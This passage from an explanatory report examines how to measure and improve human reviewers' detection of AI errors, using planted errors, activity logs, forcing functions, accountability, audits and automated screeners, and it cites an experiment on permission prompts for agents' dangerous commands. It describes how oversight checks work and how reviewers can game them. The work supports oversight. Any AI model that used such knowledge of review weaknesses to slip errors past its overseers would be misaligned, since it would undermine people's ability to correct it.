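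To check the claim that bus ridership rose 18%, the reviewer needs this year's total and last year's, both in the table on page 23. Someone who opens only page 9 scores 0, although a count of pages opened would give them credit. Someone who opens page 23 and glances at one number scores 1, because the viewer displays the whole page and the log can't show which of the two figures they read. Software could list the evidence needed to check figures, quotations and citations. This would be harder for a change to a large program, or for an omission such as the missing warning that the company would run out of money, which could have been on any of the report's 40 pages.

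### How well the signals track detection

*To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested several log measures against planted errors. In a programming course at Temple University, 55 students had up to an hour to solve a standard exercise with Clover, a tool that suggests one line of code at a time. By design, Clover occasionally suggested a line that didn't fit what the student was trying to do, such as one that counted down where the program had to count up. Students failed this "attention check" if they accepted the line without immediately changing or deleting it.

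Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with the tab key also failed more of the checks, with a rank correlation of 0.73. This is weak evidence that acceptance rate measures review quality, because accepting a planted line is also accepting a suggestion. If nobody in a class could tell planted lines from sound ones, a student who accepted 80% of all suggestions would accept about 80% of the planted ones, and a student who accepted 20% would accept about 20%. The correlation would be very high even though no student was better than another at spotting errors. The acceptance rate probably reflects how readily students accept code more than how well they judge it.

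Dwell time lacks this built-in connection, and its correlation with failed checks was only −0.26. Students who waited longer before acting failed somewhat fewer checks, but with 55 students a correlation of that size falls just short of conventional statistical significance. Dwell time averaged 12.2 seconds, far longer than it takes to read one line, so students may have spent much of it thinking about the rest of the program. Hutchison and colleagues add that a short dwell time can indicate expertise, because an experienced programmer may recognise a bad suggestion at once.

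Students who ran their code more often tended to fail more checks. Some of them may have accepted lines quickly and relied on the tests to reveal mistakes, which is a reasonable way to program. Clover would count the check as failed even if the student repaired the line a minute later. An organisation that uses planted errors should therefore score reviewers on the work they finally approve, not on their first reaction.

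Dissanayake and colleagues recorded a wider range of signals in their experiment on silent defects. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. Part of that gap must be time spent fixing the defect after finding it, so the gap doesn't show that making people spend five more minutes would lead them to catch more defects.

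Participants also spent 62% of their time not typing when they caught the defect, compared with 43% when they missed it. They may have spent some of that time reading and thinking, and some waiting for the agent to make a repair. Typing speed, deletions and cursor movements didn't distinguish caught defects from missed ones. Using logged activity to measure effort would have missed the reviewers who stopped to think.

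The eye-movement results were contradictory. Across all participants, people made fewer eye fixations per minute in tasks where they caught the defect (147, compared with 167). But the 16 participants who caught one silent defect and missed another made slightly more fixations per minute in the task where they caught the defect. The overall difference may therefore have arisen because better programmers make fewer fixations in general, rather than because people make fewer when they check code well.

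The pulse sensor in the participants' smart glasses was too noisy to use. Heart and breathing measures from a watch didn't differ reliably between caught and missed defects, and mostly showed people becoming calmer as the session went on.

Participants' own ratings were more useful, but only when the researchers compared each person's ratings with that same person's other ratings. The same 16 people rated their checking 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the defect they caught than for the one they missed. This difference may overstate how well the ratings measure checking, because people naturally feel thorough after finding a hidden bug. Across people, higher ratings did not go with longer or more active checking. Reviewers may use the scale differently, just as their normal reading times may differ.

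### Threat image projection at airports

A planted error gives the organisation an output it knows to be faulty, which the other measures lack. Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for more than 20 years, using a technique called threat image projection. Their X-ray machines occasionally add a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag.

*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes the messages that tell screeners when they have found a projected threat, missed one, or raised an alarm on a bag without a projection. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the projected threats. At many airports, under a European Union regulation, screeners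 whose hit rate is too low must take extra training and pass a test before they return to work.

The projected bomb exists only on the screen, so missing it endangers nobody. Anthropic's test of permission prompts was safe for the same reason. A planted error in a report needs a similar safeguard. The review software can show the reviewer an altered copy, then release the original whatever the reviewer decides. If the reviewer also corrects a real mistake in the copy, somebody has to transfer that correction to the original. Altered code should stay where nobody can add it to the product.

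The system also has to handle a reviewer who leaves halfway through a review, or a crash just after an approval. The safest rule is to keep a list of every output that contains a planted error and block its release until the software confirms that the original is back in place.

### Realism, difficulty and secrecy

Projected threats can look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected threats from the airport's machines, and found visible flaws in 24% of the images. A bomb might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle among neatly packed items. In 26%, the scenario was unrealistic, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. About a third of the images had at least one of the two problems. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags.

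These flaws made the test only slightly easier. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, a follow-up with 83 screeners, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) found that oddly angled threats were easier to detect, but threats that seemed to pass through other objects were not. They estimated that without the odd angles, screeners at the airport would have missed 12.8% of the projections instead of 11.7%.

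A planted error in prose can contradict the text around it. Suppose someone changes 8% to 18% in a summary but leaves a later sentence that calls the growth "modest". A reviewer can then spot the contradiction without opening the annual report, so the test measures proofreading instead of checking against the source. Whoever plants the error also has to change any other text that depends on it.

Planted errors are more natural if they are real errors from the same AI system. Evans and colleagues similarly tested radiologists with old mammograms of known cancers. But an organisation's collection of past errors includes only those somebody eventually noticed, so it probably leaves out many of the hardest ones. A few experts should also look for the planted errors with plenty of time, because missing an error that they can't find either is not evidence of a careless review.

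The choice of planted errors can change the measured hit rate more than the choice of reviewers. Participants in the Dissanayake experiment fixed 75% of the easiest silent defects and 8% of the hardest. They would have a hit rate of about 62% on a test with 80% easy errors and 20% hard ones, but about 21% if those proportions were reversed.

Riz à Porta and colleagues measured the difficulty of each projected item from a year of the airport's records, dividing the number of times screeners missed it by the number of times the machines projected it. Each item was projected at least 29 times, and the average was about 376. A company could measure the difficulty of its planted errors the same way, then compare the number each reviewer caught with the number other reviewers would have caught among the same errors.

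A measure of review quality should also report different kinds of error separately. In the spacecraft experiment by Bahner and colleagues, students who followed the aid's false diagnosis had watched for faults it failed to announce just as closely as students who caught the false diagnosis. A reviewer who is good at catching wrong figures may likewise be poor at noticing omissions from a summary.

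Reviewers can know that errors are being planted, but they must not know which items contain them. Airport screeners, for example, know that threat images are projected into bags, but not which bag will contain the next one. Reviewers who know about the programme may become more careful. That would distort a one-month audit meant to describe ordinary work, but in a permanent programme the extra care becomes part of ordinary work.

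Planted errors also raise the error rate reviewers see, and research on rare targets suggests that this will make them better at finding errors, particularly if they get feedback. Airports want this effect, but for an organisation that only wants to measure its reviewers, using fewer planted errors disturbs the work less and takes longer to produce a result. The table assumes that 1% of the AI system's own outputs are faulty and that a reviewer handles 50 outputs a day.

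| Share of outputs with a plant | Error rate the reviewer meets | Working days to reach 20 plants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 400 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 40 |
| 5% | 6.0% | 8 |

### How many plants are enough

If a reviewer catches a share *h* of *n* planted errors, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(*h*(1 − *h*)/*n*).

Anthropic's testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, a hit rate of 13.6%, plus or minus about 2 percentage points. This estimate is precise for the group, but each tester saw only one such command, so we can learn almost nothing from it about any individual tester.

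A single reviewer who catches 10 of 20 planted errors has a hit rate of 50%, plus or minus 22 points. The true figure could reasonably be 30% or 70%. Precision improves slowly:

| Planted errors | Margin of error at a 50% hit rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | ±22 points |
| 50 | ±14 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 400 | ±5 points |

The formula fails when the catch rate is near 0% or 100%. If a reviewer catches all 20 planted errors, it gives a margin of error of zero, although someone who misses one error in seven on average would still catch all 20 about 5% of the time.

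Rankings based on so few planted errors mostly reflect luck. If 20 reviewers all had a true hit rate of 50% and each saw 20 planted errors, the best would typically score about 70% and the worst about 30%. If a manager then had the top scorer train the bottom scorer, both would probably score closer to 50% the next time by chance alone, and the manager might wrongly conclude that the training had worked.

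Minimum scores have a similar problem. A reviewer who really catches 75% of errors has about a 21% chance of scoring below 70% on 20 planted errors. Hofer and Schwaninger studied when projection data can fairly assess an individual screener, and they strongly recommend using aggregated data.

Sampling error also affects estimates of how many real errors get through. Suppose reviewers catch 50% of planted errors and, over the same month, reject 30 outputs with real errors. If the real errors are as hard to find as the planted ones, there were probably about 60, of which reviewers missed about 30. But if the 50% comes from only 20 planted errors, the true hit rate could be anywhere from 28% to 72%, and reviewers could have missed anywhere from about 12 to 77 real errors.

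Pooling results from many reviewers helps, as long as the planted errors are varied. Four hundred trials made up of ten errors shown 40 times each give a good estimate for those ten errors, but a much poorer one for all the errors the AI system might make.

### A protocol for a team of 25

In this example, a team of 25 reviewers each check 50 outputs a day, 20 days a month. About 1% of the AI system's outputs contain an error, as in the table on plant rates. The team's software could log the following events.

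| Event | What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| The output appears | Time, type and length | Start of dwell time, plausible reading time |
| First action and final decision | Times, and the decision | Dwell time and total time |
| The reviewer opens evidence | Source, page and duration | Verification ratio |
| The reviewer runs a test or asks a question | Inputs, and whether they are new | Telling new checks from repeats |
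| The reviewer edits or comments | The claim or line concerned | Whether they found the planted error |
| The reviewer leaves the window | Start and end | Removing absences from the times |

The team first needs a baseline. Each reviewer checks 40 outputs, 20 of which contain a planted error. Reviewers have no queue or other duties during the test, and they know that many of the outputs are faulty. At ten minutes per output, this takes about a day per person. The baseline supplies the comparison that Anthropic's experiment lacked.

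The software then plants an error in 1% of outputs during ordinary work, at random times and in random order. Each reviewer sees about ten planted errors a month. The organisation should randomly divide the errors between the baseline and ordinary work so that neither set is harder.

A rejection should count as a catch only if the reviewer identifies the planted error. Someone who rejects the bus summary because they dislike its tone has not found the wrong percentage. A colleague also needs to re-examine the rejected outputs that had no planted error, to see how many were sound. Dividing that number by an estimate of all the sound outputs reviewed gives the false alarm rate.

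After two months, the team has results from 500 planted errors in the baseline and another 500 in ordinary work. If the hit rate was 80% in the baseline and 50% in ordinary work, it fell by 30 points, plus or minus about 6. For one reviewer, with 20 planted errors in each setting, the same fall would have a margin of about 28 points. Managers could therefore be confident that the team's hit rate falls in ordinary work, but they would know little about which reviewers' rates fall most. Six months of planted errors would narrow the margin on one reviewer's hit rate in ordinary work to about 13 points.

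The comparison doesn't show why the hit rate falls, since the baseline has more errors, more time and fewer distractions. To separate these causes, the team would have to change one at a time, for example by removing the queue for a randomly chosen half of the reviewers.

The plants can also show which signals in the log are worth watching. Let *p* be the chance that a reviewer catches a particular planted error. A simple statistical model is

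ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d* + *bV* + *cT*,

where *a* is the reviewer's general ability, *d* is the difficulty of the error, *V* is the verification ratio, and *T* is how much longer or shorter than usual the reviewer took, compared with their own typical time for that kind of output. The data determine *b* and *c*, the weights on the two signals.

Suppose *a* − *d* is −1, *b* is 2 and the reviewer took their usual time, so *T* is 0. The chance of a catch is 27% if the reviewer opened none of the necessary evidence and 73% if they opened all of it. These numbers are invented, and a real team might find that *b* is close to zero because its reviewers open everything and absorb little.

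The clock for *T* should stop when the reviewer first flags or corrects the planted error. Otherwise the time spent on repairs will make slow reviewing look more effective than it is, as it may have done in the Dissanayake experiment. The team should also test the model on planted errors that the team didn't use to fit the weights. If the signals don't improve the predictions for those errors, the team should stop collecting the signals.

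If they do, the model can estimate how well reviewers checked outputs without a planted error. An output that someone approved unusually quickly, without opening the source of its main figure, could go to another reviewer. This is a better use of the model than judging employees, because a mistaken prediction wastes ten minutes of someone's time rather than harming a career.

### Gaming, privacy and deception

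Any of these measures will become less informative if reviewers' pay depends on it. Reviewers can increase their dwell time by leaving the page open while they answer email, and raise their verification ratio by clicking on every source. Those clicks may be weak evidence of careful review, since the 11 students opened every necessary reading and still followed a false diagnosis.

Planted errors are harder to game, but reviewers could catch more of them by rejecting more of everything, which is one reason to track the false alarm rate. Reviewers could also learn to recognise the planted errors. Riz à Porta and colleagues worry that screeners who look for signs of a fake image may overlook real threats. Reviewers may also warn each other about a planted error they have seen, so the organisation has to keep replacing the planted errors.

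A manager whose bonus depends on the team's hit rate also has an incentive to game the test, and could quickly raise the rate by planting easier errors. Someone outside the team should therefore choose the errors to plant and keep the register of them.

Detailed logs also record how people work, minute by minute. Crossley and colleagues limited their keystroke logger to the boxes in which participants typed, so it collected nothing else they did on their computers. Review software can likewise record only events inside the review tool and ignore private messages and unrelated web pages. Gaze-tracking cameras and heart-rate watches are much more intrusive, and the Dissanayake experiment gives no good reason to use them.

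Planting errors also involves deception. Hutchison and colleagues didn't tell students about the planted errors, because telling them would have defeated the purpose, and the university's ethics board approved this. The students were volunteers, though, and could earn the same extra credit without taking part. Employees can't easily refuse, so an employer should tell them in advance that some outputs will contain planted errors. It should also tell them what it records and what happens to people with low scores.

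Reviewers also need to learn about each planted error afterwards. Otherwise, a programmer who has spent half an hour tracing a planted bug may search the rest of the project for its cause. Immediate feedback, which airport screeners receive, prevents this but may make people more suspicious of the next few outputs. In the Dissanayake experiment, participants fixed far more silent defects after seeing their earlier results. A team that wants to measure its usual performance could tell reviewers immediately about the planted errors they catch and reveal the ones they missed at the end of the week.

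## What raises reviewers' hit rates, and at what cost

If reviewers catch 80% of planted errors in a quiet test but 50% in ordinary work, their team might first tell them to check more carefully. Skitka's *Automation* describes an experiment that tested a similar approach. In it, 144 students used a flight simulator, alone or in pairs, with an automated aid that missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. The gauges and map were always right, so students could have caught all twelve mistakes.

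Some students were told that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others were told that they had to. A third group was also taught what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

Neither the order to verify nor the on-screen reminder had a significant effect. Students who had learned about the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those told only that they could verify, so their hit rate was 57% rather than 36%. The briefing did not significantly change how many of the overlooked events they missed.

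People who agree to verify may still not know what kind of mistake to expect, and they may soon ignore a reminder that comes with both right and wrong instructions. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude in their review that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is consistent with that, since the briefed students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. But the briefing cut commission errors by a third, and a briefing takes only minutes. Skitka doesn't report whether it also made students disregard more of the aid's correct instructions.

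Practice alone does little, perhaps because people who practice with a good system mostly learn that it is right. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) therefore added failures to the training. In their study, 24 people used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated plant. During training, some received wrong diagnoses from the aid, while others were only told that it could be wrong. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not always thoroughly enough.

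An organisation could do the same with past errors from its own AI system. This would take a few hours of each reviewer's time and a supply of realistic examples, but the effect may fade if months of sound outputs follow.

### Holding reviewers accountable

Holding people accountable gives them a reason to check, which an instruction alone does not. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested the effect of accountability on 181 students using an automated aid. Students made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. What reviewers are accountable for probably matters at work too, since someone accountable for clearing the queue has a reason to approve faster.

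The evidence from professionals is weaker. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report that making pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they already felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors. But conscientious people may both feel accountable and check more, so this doesn't show that announcing a new policy would have the same effect.

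*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a simulated combat task in which 52 students had to identify targets. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but accountability removed the difference. Accountability may therefore help most when the system is often wrong, whereas the usual difficulty in reviewing AI output is that the system is nearly always right.

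Accountability also slows decisions. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, people who expected to justify their strategy took longer to decide and did worse on their own part of a task they shared with an AI system. The AI system did better because they gave it more resources. Reviewers who answer only for missed errors may reject anything doubtful, so they have to answer for wrong rejections too.

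### Thinking before seeing the answer

A reviewer who pays attention may still let the AI system's answer replace their own judgement. Cognitive forcing functions are features that make people think before accepting an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three of them, using data from 199 people recruited on Mechanical Turk. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

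In the first version, people answered alone and could revise after seeing the AI's suggestion. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it. Other participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, or had no AI. The table gives the share of answers that named the right ingredient. The figures for when the suggestion was right are calculated from the other two columns.

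| | AI right | AI wrong | All meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40% | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 72% | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 67% | 27% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled accuracy on meals where the AI system was wrong, but people who had never seen its suggestion still did much better on them. Overall accuracy barely changed, apparently because forcing also led people to reject more good suggestions. The three versions of forcing didn't differ significantly.

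This trade-off worsens as errors get rarer. Suppose forcing corrects 19 more answers in every 100 where the AI system is wrong and spoils 5 more in every 100 where it is right. At an error rate of 1%, 10,000 outputs would yield 19 extra corrections and 495 extra spoiled answers. Forcing would be worthwhile only if an uncorrected error did about 26 times as much harm as a spoiled answer, even before counting the reviewer's time. The loss of 5 points is a rough estimate and could be due to chance, but a trial that reports only how people handle wrong advice would not show it.

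People also found the forcing versions more complex. Those who enjoy demanding thought benefited more. When the AI system was wrong, the share of them who got both the ingredient and its replacement right rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant gain.

A milder approach is to show only part of an explanation and leave the reader to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this with 264 people finding the shortest path through a network and 210 correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations helped people resist wrong suggestions better than no explanation did, but full explanations worked better still, perhaps because a path or a spelling is easy to check once someone has set out the reasons. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) likewise reports that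 people accept fewer wrong suggestions when engaging with an explanation takes little effort compared with the benefit.

For AI review, this favours requiring reviewers to do a small part of the work themselves where it would expose an error. Review software could show the table of ridership figures and ask the reviewer to work out last year's growth before revealing the summary's figure of 18%. This would take perhaps a minute, and the reviewer would see the conflict immediately. Asking the reviewer to summarise all 40 pages first would remove most of the reason for using AI.

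Nobody yet knows how long the benefit lasts, because researchers have mostly tested these methods within single sessions (de Jong, 2026, *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*). A reviewer who has to enter a figure 50 times a day may start guessing or ask another AI system for it.

### Showing how confident the system is

Reviewers could choose which outputs to check more closely if the AI system showed its confidence in each one. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 flight instructors an aid that advised them on ice building up on a simulated aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others saw its confidence updated from moment to moment. Pilots who saw the updates had fewer ice-related stalls and were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working.

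In *To Trust or to Think*, by contrast, adding the AI system's percentage confidence to an explanation did not improve results significantly over the explanation alone. The pilots were experts with a continuous display and could see how the aircraft responded, while the participants judging meals had only a number and little idea how to use it.

A confidence display takes reviewers almost no time to use, but it can help only if errors are more common among the low-confidence outputs. Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and the system marks 100 outputs as uncertain. If 6 of the errors are among those 100, a reviewer who concentrates on them sees an error rate of 6% instead of 1%. But the display also gives the reviewer a reason not to check the other 900, which contain 4 errors. If the system assigns its highest confidence to its most plausible mistakes, the display could make review worse.

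### Testing whether anyone understands the work

None of these methods helps a reviewer who no longer understands the project. In October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposed checking that understanding at companies where AI writes much of the research code. Independent experts would examine the people responsible for a piece of work, rather than the work itself.

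The auditors would choose a contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to how the company trains its models, which might consist of hundreds of separate code changes. They would study the code, results and records without telling the team that made it, then call a meeting at short notice. The team would have up to about 90 minutes to explain what the contribution does, why they designed it that way, and how it can fail. The team could use AI tools to find and display files, but not to answer questions.

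At least one person must be able to answer for each important aspect of the design, the code and the process that led to them. The standard is lower for the results, and nobody has to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since researchers generally can't. The team passes, passes on condition that it fills certain gaps, or fails. After a failure, the company would pause the release of anything that depends on the contribution until the team showed that it understood the work. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its permission to release systems, but individuals would not face discipline.

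If a share *q* of contributions would fail, the chance that *n* randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, a 90% chance would take 45 audits. The method is therefore better at detecting a widespread loss of understanding than at finding a single change that nobody understands.

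The paper proposes a pilot of 22 audits. Apart from the initial training and access, they would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, or about 52 hours per audit. That is too much for routine code but perhaps modest for a change to a company's main model.

Nobody has run the pilot, which would test whether auditors agree on grades and whether the meetings are practical. If every team passed, that could mean the teams understood their work or that the questions were too easy. The pilot also would not show whether people who pass an audit catch more errors. To find out, the company could plant errors in each team's later reviews and compare hit rates between teams with good and poor grades.

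The paper also predicts that people will study their work more carefully because an audit might follow. It cites research by Mosier, Skitka and others on people who felt accountable for their decisions. But the pilots showed that making people accountable doesn't always have the same effect as their feeling accountable.

### Asking people to check less

An organisation can also give reviewers fewer decisions, so they have more time for each. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that companies specify what an agent may do without approval, and let it finish a logical unit of work before a person reviews all the changes together. The reviewer can then notice when two changes conflict, which is hard to do while approving commands one at a time.

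The drawback is that the agent acts before the review begins. This is tolerable when the agent edits a copy of the files, because the reviewer can discard the copy. A payment or a deletion from a live database still needs approval beforehand. Mitchell and colleagues propose these arrangements but report no trials of them, so the right batch size is an open question.

Reviewers can also free up time by checking only some outputs, but it matters which ones they check. Suppose a company produces 10,000 outputs a month, of which 100 are faulty, and its reviewers have 167 hours. They can skim every output for one minute and catch 30% of the errors, or check 2,000 outputs for five minutes each and catch 80% of the errors among those.

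| How reviewers spend 167 hours | Errors among outputs checked | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Skim all 10,000 | 100 | 30 |
| Carefully check 2,000 at random | 20 | 16 |
| Carefully check the 2,000 riskiest, if these contain half the errors | 50 | 40 |

Random sampling works well for estimating the error rate but poorly for protecting customers. Risk-based sampling beats skimming here only if the selected fifth contains at least 38 of the 100 errors. The company should also consider how much damage each error would do, and keep checking a small random sample of the rest so that it notices when a kind of output it considered safe starts to go wrong.

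### Automated screening before a person

An automated screener can examine every output without getting tired, and Anthropic's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. It is still unclear what a human reviewer adds after the screener.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 outputs are faulty. A screener blocks 90% of the faulty outputs and 2% of the sound ones, leaving 9,624 outputs, 20 of them faulty. The error rate reviewers face falls from 2% to about 0.2%, and research on rare targets suggests that their hit rate may fall too. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot.

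| Arrangement | Outputs people check | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| People check everything and catch 60% | 10,000 | 80 |
| The screener works alone | 0 | 20 |
| People check after the screener and still catch 60% | 9,624 | 8 |
| People check after the screener but catch only 20% | 9,624 | 16 |

The screener is a great improvement in each case. But at $5 a check, reviewing what it lets through costs about $48,000. That is about $4,000 per error caught if reviewers still catch 60% of the errors, and about $12,000 if they catch 20%. Many companies would be right to drop the human check for ordinary outputs and keep it for those where an error could cost much more.

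Reviewers could instead check only what the screener blocked. In this example, they would check 376 outputs, nearly half of them faulty, so the rarity of errors would no longer be a problem. They could release many of the 196 sound outputs that the screener had blocked by mistake. But they couldn't catch any of the 20 errors it had missed, and they might release some of the errors it had caught.

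### When two checkers miss the same errors

The value of a second checker depends on how often it catches what the first one missed. If a screener misses 10% of errors and a reviewer independently misses 40%, 4% get through. But if the reviewer misses 90% of the errors the screener missed, 9% get through, so the second check catches only one more error in every hundred.

Two checkers are likely to miss the same errors when they use the same model or the same evidence. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes an OpenAI researcher who wrote that staff have "really no choice" but to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read the first one's output. Likewise, two people who read the bus summary without opening the annual report will both miss the wrong percentage.

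A second person can also fail to help for social reasons. The students in Skitka's experiment missed 31% of the events that the aid overlooked. If two people each missed 31% independently, they would both miss only about 10% of those events, but the pairs did not do significantly better than students working alone. The second student also had multiplication problems to solve, and each student may have left some of the watching to the other.

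It therefore makes sense to give the second checker different evidence or a different task. Comparing every figure in a summary with the company's tables requires no judgement, so a simple program could do it. The human reviewer could then start from the annual report and look for important facts that the summary omits. The program's and the reviewer's misses should overlap less than those of two people who read the same paragraph.

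### What the law can require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. Skitka's briefing gives this requirement some support, since learning about the bias reduced commission errors. But many commission errors remained, and the briefing had no measurable effect on omission errors. An organisation could meet an awareness requirement with a short course and still have reviewers who catch few errors.

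For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 also generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Checking separately is important, given how little the pairs of students gained from working together.

These requirements were originally to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in certain products that the EU already regulated from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The current deadlines are in the Act's latest consolidated text.

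Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher, doubts that such rules protect people. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that people generally can't do the oversight these policies require, so the policies make flawed systems look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the reviewer. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, then show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public decides whether to allow it.

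Gaube and colleagues agree that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, particularly when overseers have responsibility but no power to prevent harm. But they treat this as a design problem. They would assign the role explicitly, train overseers, give them time and authority, and judge the oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe.

Gaube and colleagues, like Green, ask for evidence that oversight works. They differ more over what should happen until that evidence exists. Gaube and colleagues list what to do when effective oversight is impossible as an open question for the field. Under Green's proposal, an agency without evidence could not use human oversight to justify the system.

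The experiments support Green's view of oversight as organisations often practise it, with a person, an "approve" button and an instruction to be careful. They also show that hit rates can change, sometimes by 20 percentage points, so it is too pessimistic to assume that no design could work. A regulator could require companies that rely on human review to measure their reviewers' hit and false alarm rates under ordinary workloads, and to report how much the reviewers add to any automated screening.

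Such a rule would not address all of Green's concerns. If a benefits agency's system correctly applies an unfair formula, a reviewer who compares each decision with the formula will find no error. Somebody has to decide whether the agency should use that formula before anyone reviews the system's decisions.
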